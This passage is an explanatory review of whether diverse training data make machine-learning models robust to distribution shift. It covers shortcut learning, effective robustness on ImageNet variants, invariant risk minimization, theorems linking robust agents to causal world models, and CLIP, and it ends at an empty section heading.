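# Does varied training experience make AI systems generalize robustly?

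## The claim and how robustness is measured

A machine learning model learns from examples, and engineers usually test it on further examples from the same source, called in-distribution data. Conditions change once the model is in use, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a biologist moves a wildlife camera to another valley. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the later data a distribution shift, and they call test data from a different source out-of-distribution (OOD). A model is robust to the extent that it stays accurate under the shift.

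Accuracy usually falls, and many researchers attribute the smaller drops in some models to more varied training data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 image classifiers and found that training on a more diverse dataset was the only intervention that helped against several naturally occurring shifts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, went further and named the diversity of CLIP's training images as the main cause of its robustness. CLIP is a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained to match images with their captions.

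The obvious rival explanation is the amount of data, since CLIP's training set was enormous as well as varied, at 400 million images. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) contrasts earlier work, which attributed robustness to a sufficient amount of data, with Fang and colleagues' case for diversity. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen, a machine learning researcher at MIT, described a tendency in the field to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Other possible explanations are the architecture, which is how a model's internal computations fit together, and the training objective, which is the quantity that training pushes up or down. CLIP's objective differed from earlier classifiers' objectives, so it could in principle explain the gains. The hardest explanation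 to rule out is probably coverage, the view that varied data help only because some of the many training examples resemble the test.

### The cow and the grass

Suppose someone trains a cow recognizer on photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every other animal stands somewhere else. A rule based on the animal's body and a rule based on the green ground would fit these photographs about equally well. An in-distribution test won't show which rule the recognizer learned, because the cows in it stand on grass too, but a test with cows on a beach will. The body is the relevant factor here, since it determines the right answer even when the scenery changes. Relying on the grass is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging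 conditions.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For one picture of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". For a second seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal". The opposite error also occurs. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

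Geirhos and colleagues built a small demonstration of how training can produce such a rule. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons always in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape and position predicted the answer equally well in the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which one people intended. This is the basic argument for diversity, since stars in all four corners would have made the position rule fail during training. A convolutional architecture would also have prevented this particular shortcut, because it applies the same detectors across the whole picture, but that solution requires an engineer to know in advance that position is irrelevant.

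A working test of whether a model tracks relevance is that its output should change when the relevant factor changes and stay the same when only the accompanying cue changes. For a picture of a cow on grass, the answer should change if a horse replaces the cow, but not if the same cow is moved to sand. Both conditions are necessary, because a program that answers "cow" to every picture would meet the second. The test is fair only when the animal is clearly visible. If the animal is a brown blur in the fog, the pasture is legitimate evidence, and people too recognize objects faster in their expected surroundings.

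Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, carried out the second part on a large scale. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place each object against 20 backgrounds. The accuracy of a CLIP model fell by about 24 points on average. It barely changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others, so the model's dependence on the background varies greatly by category. Some of the loss may come from the editing, if it made the pictures look unnatural or damaged the object.

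Natural photographs avoid that problem, but they can differ in more than their backgrounds. The CounterAnimals benchmark sorts real animal photographs into an easy group with common backgrounds and a hard group with unusual ones. CLIP misclassified 32% of the easy group and 47% of the hard group. But when Agarwal and colleagues located the image regions behind each prediction, background-driven errors had a similar share in both groups, about 6% and 7%. Pose, viewpoint and scale also differed between the groups, and many errors were confusions between similar species, such as jaguar and cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise found that for some CLIP models, the gap between the groups barely changed under a method designed to isolate the object. A model that fails to recognize cows on a beach may therefore be failing for reasons that have little to do with the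 background.

### Diversity of what?

"Diverse data" can mean several things for the cow recognizer. Its training images might come from many websites and photographers (diversity of sources), or from farms in many countries (places). They might include paintings and sketches (styles), or many breeds and many other animals (objects). They might show cows on grass, sand and snow, and other animals on the same backgrounds (combinations). Training might also require the model to count and locate cows as well as name them (tasks).

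A dataset can vary widely in one of these ways and little in the others. If ten thousand photographers all take pictures of cows in dairy pastures, the dataset has many sources, but the cows still appear with grass. Beery and colleagues made this point about the standard photo collections of their day. Many people had taken the pictures in many locations, which averages out personal style and clutter, but the context around each object could still be strongly biased.

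Their own experiment isolated the effect of location. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and tested it at those locations and at nine new ones in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal more than halved both error rates, to 8% and 20%, but slightly increased the ratio between them. So the scenery was probably not the whole cause, and differences in lighting or camera angle may have contributed. The training pictures from each location varied a good deal in hour, pose and species, but that variety did not make up for having only ten locations. For the same reason, a finding about variety in styles or tasks need not hold for variety in locations.

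Coverage is separate from all of these. A training set covers a test if it includes examples of the same kind. For example, one training set might show cows in pastures, barns, snow and city streets but never on a beach, while another has the same images plus 500 of cows on beaches. Recognizers trained on each set might identify beach cows equally well, but only the first would have shown that something learned elsewhere carries over. A training set can also provide coverage without diversity, as when it contains only beach cows.

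Collecting more varied pictures from the web tends to bring in more pictures that resemble the test. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, acknowledge that for models trained at this scale, it is unclear whether the usual "out-of-distribution" tests are still out of distribution. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the groups of images in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggested that the benchmarks may be too easy for large models because similar data were already in their training sets. This matters little to an engineer who knows that the recognizer will be used on beaches and can photograph cows there, but it does matter for conditions that nobody thought to photograph.

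### Effective robustness

Most of the measurements concern ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Researchers train or evaluate a model on ImageNet and then apply it to one or more of five further test sets:

- ImageNetV2 is a repeat of ImageNet's original collection procedure, with small differences in the crowdsourcing.
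- ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet categories.
- ImageNet-R consists of art, sculptures, patterns and other renditions of 200 of the categories.
- ObjectNet shows real objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong.

ObjectNet is closest to the cow-on-the-beach example because its makers deliberately varied the backgrounds. ImageNetV2 seems the mildest of the five, but models score lower on it than on the original ImageNet, even though people score about equally well on both.

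Comparing raw scores on these sets can mislead. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate under the shift, but its lead has shrunk from ten points to one. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed effective robustness, which is accuracy under the shift beyond what the model's in-distribution accuracy would predict.

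The calculation starts with a group of baseline models. For each one, researchers record its accuracy on the original test and on the shifted test, and they fit a curve β that predicts the second number from the first. They fit it as a straight line after converting each accuracy x to ln(x/(1 − x)), a scale without the ceiling at 100% that would otherwise bend the line. The effective robustness of a model f is then

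ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

The following example uses round numbers based on figures from Fang and colleagues. Suppose that baseline models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, so β(75%) = 63%. A CLIP-like model with the same ImageNet accuracy loses only 6 points and scores 69%, so ρ = 69 − 63 = 6 points. The CLIP-like model is still affected by the shift, and it may not be the best model to use. A baseline model with 85% on ImageNet might score 76% on ImageNetV2, which is higher than the CLIP-like model's 69%, even though the baseline model's ρ is zero.

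Even a worse model can have a positive ρ. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers whose training included deliberately perturbed images, using neighbouring video frames as the shift. These classifiers had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one of the video sets. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 trained without the perturbed images. They had lost even more accuracy on the ordinary frames, which raised their ρ.

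### The accuracy line

The measure makes sense only if the baseline models fall on a reasonably tight curve. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that, among 78 ImageNet models without any special robustness training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The fit on ObjectNet was nearly as good, with an r² of 0.95. Newer architectures sat further up the same line, with higher accuracy on both tests.

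In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues extended the finding to satellite images, wildlife-camera photos and several sets of small photographs, using more than 3,000 models. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by its closest match in the training set, fell on the same line as deep networks, as did networks at every stage of training. They also trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using between 1% and 80% of the images. Models trained on smaller subsets were less accurate, which placed them lower on the same line.

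Taori and colleagues had found the same on ImageNet when they cut the number of images per category by factors of up to 32, and again when they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 categories. Keeping fewer categories reduced the diversity of objects, so the second result, taken alone, looks bad for the diversity claim. But every subset came from the same source, with the same photographic habits and presumably much the same backgrounds, and removing categories of animal doesn't change the share of cows photographed on grass.

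These results weaken the case that data quantity and architecture cause effective robustness. More data still has plenty of practical value, because a model that moves up the line is also more accurate after the shift. Most of the models that rose above the line in 2020 had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. They usually gained only a point or two, though the gain reached 29 points on ImageNet-R. But two models trained on the same 300 million Google images had ρ values of 1.1 and −0.23 points. They differed in architecture and training method, so something besides the images must have affected ρ.

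The baseline also becomes a problem when models come from different training sets. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when that test was drawn from YFCC. Models score lower on a baseline test from a dataset they weren't trained on, which lowers their predicted accuracy on the shifted test and makes their actual accuracy look better by comparison. When Shi and colleagues predicted shifted accuracy from both tests together, most of the differences shrank to near zero, including the advantage of CLIP-like models. This correction is serious but may be too strong, because if varied training data raise accuracy on a varied web test, holding that accuracy fixed removes part of the effect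 that the diversity claim is about.

### Where the line fails

If improving a model on familiar data reliably improves it on unfamiliar data, shortcuts seem to do little harm. But using grass to recognize cows should help on farms and hurt on beaches, so models that rely on it more should do worse on unfamiliar data than the overall trend predicts. Several groups have since found such departures from the trend under certain conditions.

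Miller and colleagues had already reported an exception. Models with the same 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found real datasets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse after the shift. They noted that in such cases, researchers who follow the common recommendation to pick models by in-distribution accuracy will necessarily miss the best performers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when the data contain a spurious correlation, the relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy is moon-shaped instead of linear.

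In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied why higher in-distribution accuracy can go with lower accuracy after a shift. They used satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the label, and they added random errors to the labels. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy after the shift. The relation was positive when the labels had no added errors or when training stopped short of a perfect fit. The researchers argue that a model must use irrelevant features to memorize wrong labels, so a shift in those features disrupts its predictions. In a simple linear version of the problem with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift. This counts as evidence against more data as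 a general remedy, at least for models that memorize label errors.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the line's apparent generality to flaws in the tests. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a spurious cue, and shows that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audited still showed the line, which suggests that the cue had not changed in a way that would hurt models relying on it. For example, photographs of cows from a new country are a distribution shift, but a model that detects grass instead of cows will still score well if the new cows also stand on grass.

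A test that looks benign overall can also contain a harmful shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each out-of-distribution test for examples on which better in-distribution models did worse. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test but −0.60 over a subset with roughly three quarters of the images. For wildlife photographs from the same line of work as Beery's cameras, it was 0.89 over the whole test and −0.77 over a subset with about a sixth of the images. That subset tended to include bobcats that were half hidden or photographed in infrared, and to exclude those centred in daylight, as in the training images.

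A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models not used to select it. Neither random subsets nor the most often misclassified images gave the same reversal. The size of the problem varies a lot by dataset. On PACS, where models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches, the comparable subset was only 6% of the test set.

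The same subsets produced no reversal in models that learn from images and captions, such as CLIP, when the models were used without further training. Their correlations stayed between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this as evidence of robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on either side of the comparison. Both sides may have been unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public.

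## What theory says about learning from several environments

In the star-and-moon demonstration, the position rule never failed until the test. Most real shortcuts sometimes fail during training, since a few cows stand on sand, but a model that relies on grass to recognize cows can still be right most of the time. Theorists have tried to work out how much the training data must vary, and in what respect, before a learner stops relying on such a rule. In their work, an environment is one of several data sources whose correlations differ, such as the photographs taken in one country.

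### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a test case from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. Then they coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

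When the two equally large training environments are pooled, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so colour is more likely to be right when they conflict. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over the pooled examples (empirical risk minimization), so it should produce a classifier that relies on colour, with 10% accuracy in the test environment. A hundred times as many images from the same two environments would only make the 85% estimate more precise. More varied handwriting wouldn't help either, because it might bring a shape-based classifier closer to 75% accuracy but not past it.

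If a third environment of the same size is added, in which colour agrees with the label only 20% of the time, the pooled figure for colour falls to (80 + 90 + 20)/3, or about 63%, while shape stays at 75%. The most accurate rule now follows shape, and it will score 75% in the test environment too. With an environment of this size, any agreement below 55% would bring colour's average under 75%. At 20% agreement, the new environment would need to supply only a little over 15% of the data. But a third environment of equal size with 70% agreement would leave colour's average at 80%, and the most accurate rule would still follow colour. Variation helps here only if it makes colour less reliable than shape across the pooled data.

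Even then, colour keeps some influence. Colour is right 63% of the time, so a well-fitted model would be more confident when colour and shape agree. It would still answer according to shape, but its confidence would be wrong in the test environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran a closely related experiment (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They trained on two of the three original environments and tested on the third. The results for ordinary training are below.

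| Colour agreement in the two training environments | Pooled | Colour agreement in the test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 85% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 80% and 10% | 45% | 90% | 72.7% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 80% | 73.2% |

The network's accuracy came close to the 75% ceiling when training included the reversed environment, but otherwise exactly matched that of a colour rule. Each row has the same number of environments, so that number does not explain the difference.

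In the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, whereas a pure colour rule would have scored 85% and 10%. No general rule could exceed 85% on the pooled data, so the network had presumably memorized some individual images. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

The example depends on its noisy labels. If shape predicted the label perfectly, the shape rule would beat the colour rule's 85% accuracy on the pooled data, so minimizing the error would favour shape from the start. Cow photographs are closer to that case, because people label them by looking at the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that ordinary training can then find the stable rule, although they expect it to need data from a great many environments. They add that shortcuts survive because they are often simpler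 to detect than the thing of interest, and training tends to favour simple rules. A network may therefore go on using an easy cue beyond the point where the arithmetic shows that it stops reducing the error.

### The invariance objective

Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one of the original training environments and 90% in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Pooling the environments discards this clue. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the same situation with cows that stand on green pasture in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), keeps the environments separate and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

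In symbols, a representation Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. R^e(w∘Φ) is the average error of the two together in environment e. IRM solves

minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w ∈ argmin_v R^e(v∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The condition requires the same classifier w to be the best one for the given features in each environment. If Φ outputs only the colour, the best classifier has 80% confidence in the label in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single w is best in both. Features that mix colour and shape fail for the same reason. If Φ outputs only the shape, the best classifier has 75% confidence in both environments, so the condition holds. It also holds if Φ outputs no information, but the error in the first line is then high.

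Checking the condition means solving a separate optimization problem in each environment, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

minimize Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ‖∇_{w | w=1} R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

Here Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how much scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would change the error in environment e. A model that follows the colour rule with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so it is penalised in both. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

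With this method the network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. The test score is far above 17.1% but below the greyscale network's 73.0%. The result depended a good deal on the settings. *Fishr* (2021) reports that these came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,000. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to a different set of coloured digits and found IRM no better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reports that the practical version of IRM failed on variants of the task, most clearly when colour, rather than the digit, was the stable cue.

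Arjovsky and colleagues valued stability because it is connected to cause and effect. In their simplest example, a quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The random variation in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. The best linear prediction from X₁ and X₂ together gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. X₂ predicts Y very well while conditions stay the same, but because it is an effect of Y, interfering with X₂ ruins the prediction. Under their assumptions, a predictor is stable across all permitted interventions exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y.

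Environments also have to differ in a suitable way. Splitting a dataset into random halves doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable makes the parts differ, but can create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation.

### How many environments

Two environments were enough to expose a single cue, colour, but a photograph has many accompanying cues, which can vary together. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how the required number of environments grows with the number of cues. In their model, each example has a set of relevant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and d_e shortcut features, whose relation to the label changes with the environment. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments and knows which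 environment each example came from.

In the linear case, where each input is a weighted mixture of these features, IRM recovers the ideal predictor if and only if E > d_e. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses the shortcuts also satisfies the invariance condition and has lower training error than the ideal one, so IRM selects it.

Suppose, for example, that two cues accompany cows, green ground and fences, each scored with the same amount of noise. In the first environment, the green-ground score averages 3 for cows and −3 for other animals, and the fence score averages 1 and −1. In the second environment, the two cues swap averages. Each cue's reliability changes between environments, so IRM would reject either cue alone. But their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for other animals in both environments, so it looks as stable as the animal's body. A third environment in which both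 cues average 1 for cows and −1 for other animals would show that the sum is unstable, because its average for cows would fall to 2. No other weighting of the two cues is stable across all three environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that roughly d − r + d/r environments are enough in the linear case, where d is the number of measured values in each input and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. For an image with 10,000 values and 60 underlying features, that is more than 10,000 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold depends only on the number of shortcut features, so if 50 of the 60 are shortcuts, 51 environments are enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues still think that real data will seldom meet this condition. For instance, the ten camera locations in Beery and colleagues' wildlife experiment would be more than enough for one shortcut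 but far too few for 50. The number might be lower under further assumptions, such as that the representation adds up separate contributions from each factor.

The results are worse in the non-linear case, which is more realistic for images. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the relevant features on inputs near the training environments and uses the shortcuts everywhere else. Very few training examples lie in the region where it uses the shortcuts, so the IRM penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut features grows. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, this predictor gives almost the same answers as one produced by ordinary training. If the shortcuts reverse there, nearly all its answers are wrong.

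The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, not that training would find it. Still, its existence means that a good score doesn't guarantee good performance in conditions far from those in training. A good score does guarantee this if the training environments roughly cover the range of possible ones, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then do just as well. This favours the coverage explanation of why varied data help, at least when nothing else constrains what the network can learn.

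### Ordinary training against special methods

IRM is one of many methods designed to make better use of several training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, tested nine methods, including ordinary training, under identical conditions. They used seven image collections, each divided into domains, such as photographs and sketches in one collection and the locations of Beery's cameras in another. They held out one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

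On the hidden domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0%, and the best method, which aligns the statistics of the features across domains, 67.2%. On the wildlife cameras, ordinary training scored 47.2%, IRM 47.9% and the best method 49.3%. Ordinary training also beat the best published average on the four collections with well-established earlier results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was mainly due to a larger network, stronger random alterations of the training images and careful tuning. They did not rule out that further work could improve the special methods.

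The coloured digits show why tuning is difficult. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, IRM scored 10.1% in the reversed environment, no better than ordinary training. Colour still predicts the label better than shape does in those held-out images, so this method favours settings that leave the colour rule in place. When they chose settings by accuracy in the test environment itself, IRM reached 65.2% and ordinary training 30.0%. IRM can therefore find the shape rule, but in this comparison it did so only when tuned on test-environment accuracy, which nobody has for truly unfamiliar conditions.

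All nine methods trained on the same domains, so these results don't count against varied data. They suggest that the special objectives added little to what ordinary training already gained from the variety. The results are also a limited test of what IRM is for, because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, the domain changes the relation between image and label only in the coloured digits. In the other six collections, it mainly changes how the images look.

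Salaudeen and colleagues' 2025 audit suggests that shortcuts still work on most leading benchmarks. If so, removing them would do little to improve scores on those benchmarks. The 2020 averages also predate newer methods such as *Fishr*, which tries to make the variance of the gradients the same across environments, so they do not show how special methods compare today.

### What a robust agent must have learned

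In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) concluded that an agent that copes with a wide range of shifts must have learned a causal model. This is a graph of which variables influence which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike correlations alone, such a model can predict what happens when someone intervenes.

The agent in the theorem receives some information, makes a decision and obtains a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule regardless of the other variables, for example by holding it at one value. Random mixtures of such interventions also count. The theorem needs these assumptions:

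- The decision does not affect the variables on which the utility depends. Labelling a photograph meets this assumption, and steering a car does not.
- The best policy depends on how the world's variables are distributed, so that adapting to a shift takes some knowledge.
- The agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe.

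For almost all tasks that meet these assumptions, the agent's decisions under the shifts determine the full causal model of everything that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable's effects on the expected utility cancel out. The agent may know which shift has occurred. This makes the result more general, because anything required to adapt to a known shift is also required for the harder task of adapting to an unknown one.

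The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose a forecaster gains one point for correctly saying whether a pavement is wet or dry. With the sprinkler held off, the pavement is dry 80% of the time, and an outside observer wants to discover this figure. The observer tells the forecaster that with probability q someone has held the sprinkler off, and that otherwise someone has hosed the pavement wet. The pavement is then dry with probability 0.8q, so an optimal forecaster switches from "wet" to "dry" when 0.8q passes 0.5, at q = 0.625. The observer varies q, finds the switch at 0.625 and calculates 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

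The observer then repeats the procedure with the sprinkler held on, this time mixing in cases where someone has dried the pavement. If the pavement is now dry only 10% of the time, the sprinkler must influence the pavement. The full proof applies the same method to one variable after another, working backwards from the utility through its causes. The observer has to know the utility function but doesn't need to look inside the agent.

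Real agents are not optimal, so a second theorem allows for some regret, the utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The observer then recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. While the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. A third theorem proves the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for all these shifts.

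These results do not imply that varied training produces a robust agent. Richens and Everitt state that an agent with an incentive to learn a causal model may still be unable to learn it, because the training data may not contain enough information to identify the model. For example, a learner that has only features and labels from a single distribution generally cannot tell whether the features cause the labels or the reverse. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can then guarantee good decisions under every shift in the features and labels.

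"Learned" also has a weak sense here. The agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but the agent need not reason with such a model to make them. A table listing the best decision for every possible shift would also satisfy the theorem. The result is therefore compatible with both explanations of robustness, rules that carry over to new conditions and sheer coverage. The theorem also concerns an extreme kind of robustness, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles a smaller set of shifts to encode only part of the causal model.

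### New goals instead of new conditions

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in a single environment. A world model here is a prediction of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and that its transition probabilities never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The proof also assumes that the agent's chance of success on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

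An observer can then recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. The observer gives the agent a series of goals of the form "achieve this or that". Each time, the agent's action shows which of the two is more likely to succeed, and the observer estimates the probability from these choices. The result does not extend to agents whose goals all end after one step. Richens and colleagues constructed a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer cannot learn them from its behaviour.

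They also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate when the agents could handle longer goals.

The proof requires good performance on only a small set of simple goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that masters certain sets of simple tasks in an environment has, in principle, enough knowledge to perform any task there. This is a theoretical argument for training on varied tasks, but it doesn't establish how many tasks a learner must train on before it stops memorizing them one by one.

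Training on varied tasks does not replace training in varied environments, however. Suppose two variables change together at each step because one causes the other. To plan for any goal, an agent needs only the probability of each joint outcome, which is the same whichever variable is the cause. If someone then interferes with one of the variables, the agent has to know which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent could therefore achieve a very wide range of goals in its own environment and still fail in another.

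Later work extends both results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent sees the whole state. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the causal theorem to tasks in which the decision affects the environment, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. In that broad sense, the 2025 paper's conclusion is less surprising than its title suggests, and Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

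## What made CLIP robust

The theory of invariant learning assumes that each training example is labeled with the environment it came from. CLIP's 400 million captioned images had no such labels, yet CLIP lost much less accuracy under distribution shift than earlier classifiers. It differed from them in several ways, including its captions, its objective, and the number and kind of its training images, so its robustness alone could not show which difference was responsible.

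### How CLIP learns and classifies

An ordinary image classifier assigns each picture a label from a fixed set. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead trained two networks together. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. A picture and a caption count as similar when their lists, treated as arrows in space, point in nearly the same direction.

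Each training step compared every picture with every caption in a batch of 32,768 picture-caption pairs. It then adjusted both networks to raise the similarity scores of the true pairs and lower the rest, which is called a contrastive objective. With three pairs, showing a cow, a bicycle and a bowl of soup, training would make nine comparisons, then raise three of the scores and lower the other six. This procedure doesn't favour the cow over the grass around it, because any visual cue is useful if it helps separate the right caption from the wrong ones.

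To classify a picture, a user writes each category into a sentence, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the sentence most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet this way, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately collected images of a wide range of subjects. They searched for images whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query. The basic list of queries included every word that appears at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The cap prevented the most common subjects from dominating, but it did not control the backgrounds, so nearly all the pictures kept for the query "cow" could show grass.

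### Robustness before and after fitting to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural distribution shifts: the five ImageNet variants described earlier and two sets of video frames. A standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet-101, made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet itself. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets was up to 75% smaller for zero-shot CLIP models.

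CLIP may have been robust partly because it had not trained on ImageNet and so could not have learned patterns peculiar to it. Radford and colleagues add that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation found in both its training data and the test. If cows stand on grass both in ImageNet and across the web, testing the model zero-shot does not prevent it from using grass to identify cows.

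Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image features, using ImageNet's labelled training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely follows ImageNet's collection procedure, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. They asked whether the gain on ImageNet came mainly from spurious correlations, and said they had no confident answer.

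Effective robustness must fall when ImageNet accuracy rises and accuracy on the shifted datasets does not, so comparing zero-shot CLIP with a classifier fitted to all of ImageNet is slightly unfair. A classifier fitted to 16 labelled pictures per category is a fairer comparison because it matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, and it was still less robust. Both used the same image features, which CLIP had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Varied training data were therefore not enough to preserve the full robustness benefit once a narrower dataset determined how the model used those features.

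### Ruling out causes

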